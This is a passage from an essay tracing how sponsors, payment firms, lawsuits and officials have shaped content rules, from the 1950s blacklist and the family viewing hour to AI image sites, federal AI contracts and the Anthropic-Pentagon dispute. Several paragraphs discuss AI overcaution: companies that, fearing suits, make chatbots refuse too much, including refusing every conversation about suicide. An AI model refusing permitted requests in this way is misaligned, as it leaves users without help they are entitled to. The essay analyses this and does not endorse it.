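A rule against controversial performers is less neutral than it sounds, because anyone can make a performer controversial by complaining. The rule therefore lets the best-organised complainers decide who works. *Miss Muir Seen Convicted Without Day in Court* (Heinl Radio-Television News Service, 1950) quotes Jack Gould of the *New York Times*, who argued that General Foods had in effect judged the charges by doing exactly what the protesters asked. The company had also been more patient with other stars. When Kate Smith offended spiritualists by calling all mediums fakes, General Foods told her to stop and kept her on. Muir publicly denied links with four of the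 nine organisations listed against her and explained the other five, but she did not get her job back.

### Hiring nobody could see

Muir's dismissal was unusual because the public heard about it. An executive at the advertising agency told Miller that it happened on a summer weekend when the senior people were away. Otherwise, he said, the agency would have blamed the scenery or the script and quietly changed the cast a week later.

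Most people in *Red Channels* lost work less visibly, because producers did not consider them for parts. One agent had a list of seventeen well-known clients and performers he no longer bothered to suggest. A lawyer with clients in the industry believed all 151 people listed had lost some work, including a few who did not know it. This is what we would expect from the invented numbers, since a producer loses least by avoiding someone before hiring them. It also means nobody can count the programmes and performances the blacklist prevented.

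Laurence Johnson, who owned four supermarkets in Syracuse, New York, made the threat to sales look real. According to Cogley's *Report on Blacklisting*, Johnson told food manufacturers that he would hang a sign over their products saying the companies employed "subversives". One sponsor described receiving a telegram from Johnson at one o'clock, another from the local American Legion post at two, and a third at three from a veterans' committee run by one of Johnson's employees.

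Sponsors rarely tested how many shoppers Johnson could influence. When his supporters urged people to protest to Alcoa, which sponsored the journalist Edward R. Murrow, the company received no letters. In Syracuse, the six local stations agreed with the university's broadcasters to ignore complaints that lacked adequate evidence, and the local protests about records ended. A sponsor that resisted alone would have borne the whole risk of a boycott, but the stations shared that risk, and Johnson could not easily punish them all.

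General Foods also kept an actor when dropping him became expensive. Philip Loeb, who played the father in *The Goldbergs*, was also listed in *Red Channels*. Gertrude Berg, the show's writer and star, reportedly said that if General Foods fired him, she would tour the country asking people not to buy its products. The company kept him and announced that it would require proof before acting on complaints about loyalty. But it dropped the programme some months later, citing costs. When NBC revived the show in 1952, Loeb was not in the cast. He killed himself in 1955, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications.

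The blacklist had causes besides fear of lost sales. In September 1950 the trade magazine *Tide* asked a panel of leading advertising people whether advertisers and agencies should be concerned with performers' political ideologies, and 88 percent said yes. A vice-president at Kraft wrote to Johnson that his crusade was heartening. Some executives probably agreed with the campaigners and would have screened performers even without a threat to sales. Others complied with a system they disliked. In a survey in *Report on blacklisting* (1956), 49 of 64 people in the industry said that blacklisting did more harm than good, and three said the opposite.

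### From Communist ties to opinions

The blacklist was viewpoint control from the beginning, because it punished people for the causes they had supported. According to Communication Currents, few of the people listed in *Red Channels* were current members of the Communist Party, but nearly all had worked for civil rights or immigrants' rights.

The pressure then widened. Networks and agencies developed ways for performers to clear themselves of suspected Communist ties, and by 1955 NBC was asking one actor for a letter from the president of Aware, Inc., a pressure group against Communism in entertainment. Aware's twelve-step guide to clearance told performers to disclose their past connections in writing, identify whoever had drawn them in, and offer to help the FBI and congressional committees. It also told them never to support the "Communist or crypto-Communist element" in their union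 on any issue, however attractive. Cogley reports that signing a petition against admitting Communist China to the United Nations could help a performer get cleared.

Vincent Hartnett, who wrote the introduction to *Red Channels* and sat on Aware's board, would not count membership of Americans for Democratic Action as evidence of anti-Communism because he thought the group was soft on Communism at home. Opposing the blacklist was also suspect, so a performer could be a sincere anti-Communist and still fail the vetting.

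Hartnett argued that he was only redressing a balance. He said Communists and their sympathisers had long given jobs to their friends, which kept anti-Communists out just as effectively. If producers did hire this way, they were controlling viewpoints too, and the ACLU said it opposed blacklisting from either side. But by 1955 many conservatives in the performers' union had also lost patience with Aware, and the members voted 982 to 514 to condemn it.

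No broadcasting code contained any of this. A station could follow all of the 1952 television code, including its call for fairness on controversial issues, while its sponsors refused to employ anyone on a blacklist.

### John Henry Faulk's libel suit

John Henry Faulk, a Texan radio and television performer, sued Aware, Hartnett and Johnson for libel. The case went to the jury on 28 June 1962 (The Texas Observer, 1962). The jury awarded Faulk $1 million in compensation and $1.25 million in punitive damages against each of Aware and Hartnett (Leagle). Johnson had died before the verdict, so the jury could not award punitive damages against him. An appeal court later found these sums grossly excessive and cut the compensation to $400,000 and the punitive damages to $100,000 for Hartnett and $50,000 for Aware (LexPlug, *John Henry Faulk v. Aware, Inc., Hartnett, and Johnson*).

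The reference article *John Henry Faulk v. Aware, Inc., et al* overstates the verdict's effect by crediting it with ending institutional blacklisting. In September 1963 the folk singer Pete Seeger was still being asked to sign a loyalty oath for the television show *Hootenanny*, which he refused to do, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *TV Censorship*. The blacklist was also losing support for other reasons, including Senator Joseph McCarthy's fall in 1954.

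The verdict did make accusations much more expensive for the accusers. Before it, a group could circulate a damaging claim for little more than the cost of postage, while the sponsor and performer bore the consequences. But libel law only protects people against false claims. An actor who had joined a left-wing group had no case, and a sponsor could still decline to hire him.

### The gas company and the Nuremberg trial

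Sponsorship also led broadcasters to cut material that nobody had complained about. On 16 April 1959 the CBS drama series *Playhouse 90* broadcast *Judgment at Nuremberg*, a play about the trial of Nazi judges. At the climax, Claude Rains, as the American judge, asks how anyone could expect him to understand the extermination of men, women and children, and the sound cuts out while his lips keep moving. CBS had removed the words "gas ovens" because the American Gas Association was sponsoring the programme, according to *The Glory and the Dream* (Manchester, 1973).

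Today in Civil Liberties History's *Just Don't Mention Gas Chambers* claims that the broadcast contained no reference to gas chambers. Time's contemporary review complained of naive censorship, but also described film clips of the concentration camps and their crematoriums. Viewers could therefore still see how the Nazis had disposed of their victims, even though the actor could not say the words.

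This restriction was limited to one subject. The association didn't want its product linked to something ugly, and it would presumably have objected to the phrase in any play, whatever the play said about the Nazis. The cut badly damaged the scene, but it didn't help anyone who wanted to argue for the defendants.

### The campaign against violent programmes

The campaign against television violence in the 1970s was much larger than Johnson's. The National Parent-Teachers Association, the American Medical Association and the National Citizens' Committee for Broadcasting formed a loose coalition in 1975. MacCarthy recounts that they trained volunteers to apply the researcher George Gerbner's index of violent acts and to record which companies advertised during the most violent programmes. After the first reviews in summer 1976, they threatened to organise a boycott unless violence fell by autumn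 1977.

Advertisers wrote new guidelines steering their money away from violent shows. The 1977–78 season had substantially fewer action programmes than the previous season. The networks cancelled the weaker programmes and added no new ones, and those that survived showed less violence.

The campaign probably deserves some, but not necessarily all, of the credit. Networks cancel weak programmes every year, and they were already under pressure from Congress and the FCC over violence. Action programmes returned in the mid-1980s, after the coalition had declared victory and moved on. This fits a commercial explanation, since the networks had less to fear once nobody was monitoring the advertisers.

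The restriction remained limited to violence. Volunteers counted a punch the same way whether a policeman or a striker threw it. An advertiser could check the count by watching the programme, whereas Aware's test of sincerity depended on the group's own opinion. The violence index also had a drawback, because a play that showed a beating to condemn it could score as badly as one that presented it as entertainment. However, this did not disadvantage one political side more than the other.

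### Payment firms, adult games and AI image sites

Today a website may have no sponsor, but it usually needs to take card payments. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks and payment processors that handle their transactions, which in turn set conditions for online shops. A campaigner who persuades one of these firms can affect thousands of products at once.

In July 2025 Valve prohibited "certain kinds of adult content" on its site Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Developers now had to meet the standards of payment processors and banks, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had organised letters to payment companies about games it said depicted rape, incest and child exploitation. Insider Gaming's *Itch.io is The Latest Site to Strike Down Adult Games* reported that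 Itch.io, a shop for independent games, had removed all its adult titles from search and browsing.

The firms disagreed about who was responsible. The processors cited a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand, according to TweakTown's *Mastercard's policies led to adult game censorship*. Mastercard denied requiring any restriction and said it allowed all lawful purchases. SQ Magazine reported that Stripe, a payment processor, blamed its banking partners. Each firm may have been telling the truth, because a processor that fears losing access to a card network has good reason to read a vague rule about the network's reputation strictly, even if nobody orders it to.

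Itch.io soon began relisting some free adult games but left the status of the paid ones unresolved. This is good evidence that the restriction came from the payment system, because the site could safely restore games that took no payments.

Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and generate pictures, tried to satisfy its payment firms in 2025 by tightening its rules. It banned content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and made pictures of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, and from 23 May its users could not buy the site's currency or start new memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai then banned models designed to imitate real people, citing new laws as well as the payment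 firms. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted pornography and celebrity models.

Much of the banned material remained available elsewhere. Civitai's users copied more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A payment firm can stop a site from taking payments, but people who already have a copy of a model can share it without paying anyone.

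The pressure continued in 2026. In September pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists, suspended sexual and violent fiction, including years-old posts, and openly named payment processors as the cause (Amber V, 2026, *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction*). Two months later it partly stopped taking Mastercard, which affected creators of adult work (Amber V, 2026, *pixiv FANBOX partially discontinues Mastercard support*). In the United States, by contrast, the head of the Federal Trade Commission objected to blocks on buying certain games (Beckers, 2026, *Directeur FTC keurt blokkade voor de aanschaf van bepaalde games af*).

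Payment firms risk lawsuits as well as bad publicity. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that Visa must face claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and related sites. The same judge dismissed the claims against lenders that had financed Pornhub's parent company, according to Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*. The ruling only lets the case against Visa continue, but it gives every payment firm a reason to avoid sites where abuse material might appear, because handling a payment there, even for a lawful drawing, earns a tiny fee and could, in the worst case, lead to a lawsuit.

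These restrictions have mostly been limited to the kinds of content they were meant to cover. Incest games and sexual images of real people don't represent one side of a political argument, and the bans on real people's likenesses applied to everyone. Some people in the games industry fear that LGBTQ creators will be targeted next, according to an interview in 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*. Shops would be controlling viewpoints if they removed a gay romance but kept an equally explicit straight one. Itch.io removed every adult title, gay and straight alike, so its action isn't evidence of such a bias.

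The largest AI companies are in a stronger position than Civitai. A card network that cut off ChatGPT would lose many transactions and anger millions of its cardholders. Payment pressure is therefore likely to matter most for small sites that specialise in sexual images, and least for the general chatbots most people use.

### App stores, business customers and lawsuits

An app store can do more damage to a company than a payment firm can, because it can remove the company's entire app from the place where people usually get software for their phones. Apple has long barred pornographic apps from its store, a rule about subject matter that gives a chatbot company a reason to keep explicit material out of its app. The company can still offer a less restricted service on the web, much as comics publishers escaped their code by switching to magazines.

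Business customers most closely resemble the old sponsors, since they pay for the product and worry about what appears beside their name. But a sponsor in 1950 had to change the programme for every viewer, while a bank that buys access to a model can tell it to discuss only banking without affecting anyone else. Many of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are defaults that business customers can adjust in this way. An instruction to avoid politics is a subject rule, while an instruction to praise one party would be viewpoint control, but only in that customer's product. The danger to other users is greater if an AI company trains its general model to suit its most cautious customers, because then everyone gets the same caution.

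Lawsuits affect the general product more directly. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, and in October Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators were also asking questions, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

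Restrictions like these concern age and self-harm, not political opinion, but they could still affect a political debate if a company applied them crudely. A model that refused every conversation about suicide would also refuse to discuss whether doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives. This would hinder both sides of the debate, so the restriction would still be a subject rule, though a very broad one.

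The expected-cost comparison also fits these cases, but the possible loss on one side is much larger and more serious. A death can lead to a large judgment against the company, while a needless refusal usually annoys one user. The company will therefore tend to refuse too much, even if it cares only about money. Users can see a refusal and complain about it, but they can't see features the company never built, just as viewers in 1950 couldn't see which actors had never been hired.

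### Midjourney and Xi Jinping

The clearest case of commercial pressure leading an AI company to restrict a viewpoint involved access to a foreign market. In 2022 Midjourney, an AI image generator, banned pictures of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The ban became widely known in 2023, and Xi was then the only world leader it covered, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). Users could still mock Joe Biden or Vladimir Putin.

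Midjourney's founder, David Holz, wrote that the company wanted to "minimize drama" and that political satire in China was "pretty not-okay". In a statement that Boucher quotes from the *Washington Post*, he said that letting people in China use the technology mattered more than letting others generate satire. According to Fox News, Holz said the ban followed abuse by users.

Midjourney's ban covered all pictures of Xi, flattering or mocking, but Holz explained it as a limit on satire. It hindered Xi's critics far more than his supporters, who already had official portraits everywhere. The ban also applied worldwide, as Document Journal pointed out, though Chinese law did not bind users in other countries. McLaughlin, in *Midjourney CEO Says 'Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay'*, accused such companies of managing the reputations of authoritarian governments. MGM had made a similar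 bargain when it moved the setting of *Idiot's Delight* out of Italy.

Holz's defence has some merit. If the Chinese government had blocked Midjourney, people in China would have lost a tool they could use for almost everything else, and critics of Xi abroad had other ways to make a cartoon. Midjourney's ban may therefore be justified, but it still isn't neutral.

Before the 2024 American election, Midjourney also blocked images of Biden and Donald Trump. Journalists who asked it for an image of the two men shaking hands at the beach got a banned-prompt warning, according to AP's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*. Holz said he did not care much about political speech and did not want to spend all his time policing it, which is plausible for a company with eleven employees. The rule covered both candidates and did not extend to other subjects.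 It is unclear whether Midjourney still enforces the ban on Xi.

### Is this ordinary consumer choice?

Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, gave the best-known defence of sponsors. He wrote that his company had about 85,000 shareholders and advertised only to sell more tobacco and earn them a profit, so hiring a performer likely to offend the public would waste their money. On this view, Muir's opponents were customers expressing a preference, and General Foods listened to them as it would have listened to complaints about its products.

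 Put simply, a sponsor bought airtime to sell cigarettes, and it had no duty to employ anyone who made that harder.

Part of this is right. The ACLU told General Foods that Muir had no constitutional right to appear on the programme and that her opponents had every right to protest. Shoppers who dislike a company's choices can buy another brand, and they should be free to tell their neighbours why. The parents and doctors who campaigned against violent television did the same publicly, with figures that anyone could check.

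But the ACLU also distinguished between declining to watch a performer and trying to keep everyone else from watching. A viewer who disliked Muir could switch channels, but the callers wanted to make that choice for the whole audience, most of whom never knew that anyone had made it. Hahn's argument also depends on complaints being a fair sample of what the public wants. Most sponsors never checked whether they were, and General Foods' letters suggest that they were not.

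The defence is even weaker for payment firms. A person who tries to buy a lawful adult game has already made a consumer choice, and the shop wants to sell it, but a third party stops the sale. A payment firm can fairly refuse to handle illegal material or carry a serious legal risk, but when it acts to protect its brand from a letter-writing campaign, it overrules one group of customers to satisfy another.

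## Government pressure without a law

Jawboning is official pressure on a private company to restrict or change speech when no law or order requires it to. An official can threaten a company with an investigation, a new law or the loss of a licence, whereas sponsors and payment firms can only take their business elsewhere. The company may change what it publishes even if the official never acts.

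Officials can also influence speech through laws, persuasion and purchasing. A law binds every company it covers, and a company that objects can challenge it in court. Persuasion carries no penalty, so a company can ignore an official who argues that its programmes are too violent. Like any customer, a government agency may specify how the software it buys should behave, and a supplier that dislikes the terms can give up the sale. Such a condition becomes jawboning if officials use the contract to change what the supplier offers everyone else, or if they punish the supplier for refusing by doing more than buying from someone else.

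Some lawyers use the word only for unlawful pressure, as the Knight First Amendment Institute does in *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo*. The broader meaning is more useful here because lawful pressure can also change a content code.

### Persuasion and coercion in American law

The legal test comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a Rhode Island commission had pressed book distributors not to carry titles it found objectionable. The commission couldn't ban a book, but it could recommend prosecution, and a policeman usually visited the distributor afterwards to ask what he had done about the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that officials may not suppress speech through the "threat of invoking legal sanctions and other means of coercion".

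In 2024 the Court applied this rule to Maria Vullo, New York's former financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused her of using her power over insurers to make them drop it. Three firms, Chubb, Lockton and Lloyd's, had paid large fines over the NRA's insurance scheme and agreed to stop working with the group, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024). The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA had alleged a First Amendment violation, but they did not decide whether its allegations were true.

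Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "can share her views freely and criticize particular beliefs" but cannot use state power to punish or suppress views she dislikes, according to JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes this as a line between attempts to "convince" and attempts to "coerce". Courts look at the official's authority, the tone of the message, whether it mentioned consequences, and how the recipient responded, and no single factor is decisive. The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* explains that the lower court was wrong to judge each of Vullo's actions separately.

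The test protects speakers less than it might seem to, because the company that receives the threat often finds it cheaper to obey than to sue. The publisher or group it dropped must then bring the challenge and prove that the official caused the decision. In another 2024 case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court dismissed claims that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts, mainly because the plaintiffs could not trace the removals to those officials. A user whose chatbot refuses a request would have the same difficulty proving that an official caused the refusal.

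### Warnings to radio, television and comics

The radio code of 1939 followed a public warning. On 12 November 1938, two weeks after Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* alarmed listeners, FCC chairman Frank McNinch told broadcasters in a national radio address, "If you can't police yourself, someone else will do it for you," as MacCarthy reports. *Broadcasting* magazine thought an enforceable code would be "worth the price" if it kept the FCC out of programming. The NAB adopted one the following July, and the FCC's chairman publicly approved.

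The industry got only part of what it hoped for. It had also feared that the FCC would limit the networks' control over stations, and in 1941 the FCC adopted rules that did so.

In April 1951 the NAB set up a committee to consider a television code. The next month Senator William Benton introduced a bill to create an eleven-member citizens' board that would report each year on whether broadcasters were serving the public. The board could not have banned anything, but the FCC could have used its reports when it renewed licences. The NAB began drafting its Television Code in July and had adopted it by the end of the year. Congress never created the board, but Benton's bill probably sped up work the NAB had already begun.

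Comics publishers adopted their code in October 1954, six months after a Senate subcommittee's hearings on comics and delinquency. In its 1955 report, the subcommittee rejected government censorship but left open stronger measures if the industry failed to control itself.

Both sides can gain from such an arrangement, because the official gets credit for acting without having to defend a law in court, and the industry gets to write its own rules. The threat can work even if it is not very likely to be carried out, since a small chance of a large loss can justify a small concession. Sponsors dropped actors over a few telephone calls for the same reason.

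Broadcasters refused to restrict advertising when doing so was expensive. In the 1960s tobacco companies supplied a tenth of broadcast advertising revenue, and the NAB did not restrict their commercials despite growing concern about smoking. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television. By contrast, the NAB code limited advertising during children's programmes to nine and a half minutes an hour. In 1974 the FCC accepted that limit as sufficient and declined to set its own.

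Broadcasters also valued the right to ignore their own code. In 1963 the FCC proposed to make the NAB's limits on advertising time compulsory for every station. The industry opposed this and asked Congress for help, and the FCC dropped the proposal after the House passed a bill against it. For some time, however, FCC staff could renew a station's licence on their own authority only if the station kept to the limits.

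Officials sometimes offered a reward instead of a threat. In 1969 Senator John Pastore suggested that the networks let the NAB's Code Authority clear entertainment programmes before broadcast. In return, he would work with them on a law to make licence renewal easier. NBC and ABC agreed, but CBS refused because it did not want a "single final arbiter" of what went on air.

### The family viewing hour

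Five years later CBS led the campaign to let the NAB judge programmes. The best record of why it did so is *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976), an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California that draws on weeks of testimony and memos network executives wrote at the time.

Richard Wiley, who chaired the FCC in 1974, did not want to regulate programmes. In May he told Senator Pastore that it was too early to act on television violence. A few weeks later the House Appropriations Committee, which had a say over the FCC's budget, complained about violent programming for the fifth year running. It ordered the FCC to report by 31 December on "specific positive actions" to protect children, and said it might consider "punitive action" if the FCC did not comply. The Senate's committee joined in, and all of this happened before the FCC put pressure on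 anyone else.

Wiley's office first asked the NAB to restore some older wording on violence to its code, but the NAB's review board refused at the start of October. A few days later FCC staff gave Wiley several options for formal action. One office recommended a policy statement that emphasised "'jaw-boning' and self-regulatory efforts". The law prohibited the FCC from censoring programmes, but the FCC could renew a station's licence only if renewal served the public interest. It could therefore announce what it considered against the public interest, and stations would infer that broadcasting such material might put their licences at risk.

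Wiley thought formal action would be unwise and doubted it was constitutional. He chose instead to do something "more quick and more dramatic", but let his staff continue drafting rules, and the trade press reported that they were doing so. On 10 October he told Illinois broadcasters that if self-regulation failed, the government might have to act "whether you like it or whether I like it".

In November he held two meetings with the networks. At the first, he proposed that programmes needing a warning should not start before a set hour, and suggested nine in the evening. At the second, on 22 November, he met the networks' presidents in his office for two hours. NBC and ABC said they already had the problem under control. Arthur Taylor, the president of CBS, said there was a problem and that CBS intended to do something about it.

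Taylor was partly sincere, but he also wanted his competitors bound. When CBS had improved its children's programmes in the past, independent stations picked up the kind of programme it had dropped and won the children over. Wiley replied that the FCC might deal with those stations by adding questions about sex and violence to the licence renewal forms. David Adams of NBC recorded this as "not very veiled threats".

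NBC already opened its evenings with family programmes, but it did not want to promise to do so permanently, in case tastes changed. On 27 November Adams wrote to NBC's president that a common approach by all the networks would serve them better than "driving the matter to regulatory action". NBC had decided to go along, but for tactical reasons it left the commitment out of its statement to Wiley, who therefore didn't know that he had succeeded.

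Outsiders had no part in this. Nicholas Johnson, a former FCC commissioner who by then led a viewers' group, asked to observe the talks. Wiley replied that this would serve no useful purpose.

On 18 December the *New York Times* reported that Wiley might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage. Taylor was furious, because any move by CBS would now look like surrender, and he told Wiley to stop pressuring the networks. CBS had been drafting a letter to Wiley, but that day it produced a draft addressed to Wayne Kearl, chair of the NAB's review board. The judge could not be sure that the article caused the switch, but addressing the letter to Kearl made the proposal look like the industry's own idea. Two days later Wiley rang NBC to deny that he had meant to threaten anyone, and added that the FCC would open an inquiry if the networks did not agree.

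CBS delivered its letter on 30 December. The NAB's review board approved the change in February 1975, and the NAB adopted it in April, according to LexPlug's *Writers Guild of America v. American Broadcasting*. From that autumn, stations were not to show entertainment "inappropriate for viewing by a general family audience" between 7 and 9 p.m. Eastern time.

Most action series moved to later hours. CBS also moved *All in the Family*, a comedy in which a bigoted father argues about politics with his liberal son-in-law, but called the move an ordinary scheduling decision. Network editors began to check other early-evening comedies closely for sensitive themes and language.

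### The writers' lawsuit

On 30 October 1975 the Writers Guild and several producers sued the FCC, the networks and the NAB. They argued that the government had coerced the industry into adopting the rule. Norman Lear, who produced *All in the Family*, brought a second suit for damages.

Judge Warren Ferguson ruled in their favour on 4 November 1976. He found that Wiley's pressure was a "crucial, necessary, and indispensable cause" of the policy, and that Wiley had threatened action he believed to be unconstitutional. Ferguson took no position on whether a family hour was a good idea. He held that officials could suggest one and any network could choose to keep it, but the FCC could not impose it with threats and the NAB could not enforce it. He refused to order CBS to move *All in the Family* back.

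An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1979, holding that the FCC should have considered the dispute first. Ferguson had rejected that argument because the FCC was unlikely to be impartial about its own chairman. In September 1983 the FCC found that Wiley had not coerced anyone and that the broadcasters had acted voluntarily. The finding made little practical difference because the NAB had already abandoned its codes after an antitrust case.

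Ferguson's account is more convincing. The appeals court reversed him over who should decide the case first, not over what Wiley had done, and the FCC was judging its own conduct. The networks' witnesses testified that government pressure had hardly mattered, but the networks' memos from 1974 contradict that testimony. CBS told its chairman, William Paley, that the plan would satisfy the public, Congress and the FCC.

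But his finding that nothing would have happened without Wiley is a little too strong. Viewers had been complaining, one member of the NAB's board had emptied a briefcase full of their letters onto the table, and NBC already began its evenings with family programmes. Wiley's pressure turned a habit that any network could abandon into a public rule that applied to all of them.

Under the test the Supreme Court used in *Vullo*, this looks like coercion. Wiley had authority over licences, he mentioned consequences, and the networks gave in. Only his often friendly tone counts the other way, and the judge noted that Wiley could disavow a threat and then deliver the same threat as a friend.

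The family hour restricted subjects more than viewpoints. It applied to violence and sex regardless of which characters were involved, and a programme could still air at nine. *All in the Family* is the main reason to doubt this, because it lost its early audience while a sitcom that avoided politics kept its place. That made topical comedy harder to schedule, but it did not favour the father's opinions or the son-in-law's, since both lost the early audience.

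### Federal contracts for AI models

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully, admit uncertainty, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that developers may not deliberately build "partisan or ideological judgments" into these models unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

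Most of that wording favours no side, but the order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a name for programmes whose supporters are mostly on the left. A developer that trained a model to promote such programmes would know that it risked losing federal sales, while only the general wording would cover a developer that trained one to oppose them. The order therefore treats the two sides less equally than its principle of "ideological neutrality" suggests.

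The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then spent most of 2026 turning the order into contract language. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for all its AI contracts. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. If a company tested its model for bias against racial groups, the government might consider the test itself ideological.

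The draft also let the government test models with its own undisclosed questions, and the June version kept this power. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, an analysis by another law firm, Jenner & Block, says that officials would have to reveal their methods only when they used the results against a contractor, and that the contractor might also have to pay part of the cost of removing the model.

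Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, is milder. It drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that are accurate and objective, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. If the government ends a contract because of a contractor's failure, the contractor owes at most a quarter of the order's value towards removing the model.

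Officials can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. A vague standard in a secret test can have much the same effect as one in a contract, because a supplier that doesn't know the questions has good reason to avoid anything an examiner might dislike.

The Defense Department has kept closer to the order. On 20 October it sent its purchasing officials model contract terms for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles". It told them that compliance was mandatory, but let them adapt the wording to each purchase. A company selling to both agencies in late 2026 may therefore face different terms from each.

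These are purchasing conditions, not jawboning. A company can decline the contract or give agencies a version of its model with separate instructions. The conditions could still affect the public. Training a separate model is expensive, so a company may prefer to train one that suits the government and sell it to everyone. Testers could check for this by sending matched requests from each side of an issue to the public and government versions, before and after a contract begins.

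### State attorneys general

US state attorneys general come much closer to Wiley's methods. They enforce consumer-protection laws and can investigate or sue an AI company without new legislation.

In August 2025, after news that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies, warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." Meta had already removed the rule, after reporters asked about it, so the letter can't have caused that change. Four days after the letter, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, but by then it was also facing a Senate inquiry. In December, dozens of attorneys general asked for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning answers that flatter users or encourage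 false beliefs.

Such letters concern harm to users and have little to do with political opinion. Much of what they describe may already be illegal, and warning a company that it could be breaking the law is an ordinary part of an official's job. The risk, as with the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, is that companies respond too broadly.

Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, went further in July 2025. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots ranked Trump last when asked to rate the past five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded internal records on how the companies trained their models, and suggested that biased answers might break the state's consumer-protection law. He had the power to sue and was objecting to an opinion the chatbots gave, which makes this a clearer attempt at viewpoint control than anything Wiley did.

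### China's rules are law

In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public are legally bound by rules that seven government agencies issued and that took effect in August 2023. The rules require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. This is viewpoint control, since content may defend the system but not call for its end.

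Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer must include some about China's political system and history, so the model has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse the whole subject. A model that met both targets could seem quite open in ordinary use while refusing almost every request on one side of an issue.

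Even there, some of the pressure is informal. The phrase "core socialist values" is so broad that a company cannot know exactly what an official will object to. To be safe, it may restrict more than the law demands, as American studios did when they made a single version of each film to satisfy the strictest censors.

### Pressure for looser rules

Officials sometimes want companies to restrict less. The Justice Department's 1938 lawsuit led Hollywood's trade association to limit Breen's power over political films. In 1945 the FCC made an Ohio radio station's ban on selling airtime for controversial issues untenable, and the NAB loosened its code. More recently, the head of the Federal Trade Commission objected when payment firms blocked lawful games.

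The largest dispute of this kind over AI began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop the limits, and it refused. He then declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The demand for different terms was an ordinary purchasing condition, but the risk label also kept other contractors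 from using Claude in defence work. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the court held the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorised uses. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, and on 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

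Anthropic's limits restrict how customers use a model, not which opinions the model expresses. The dispute still matters for content rules, because an official who can make a company drop one kind of limit could use the same contracts to demand changes to another.

### Were the commercial codes state censorship at one remove?

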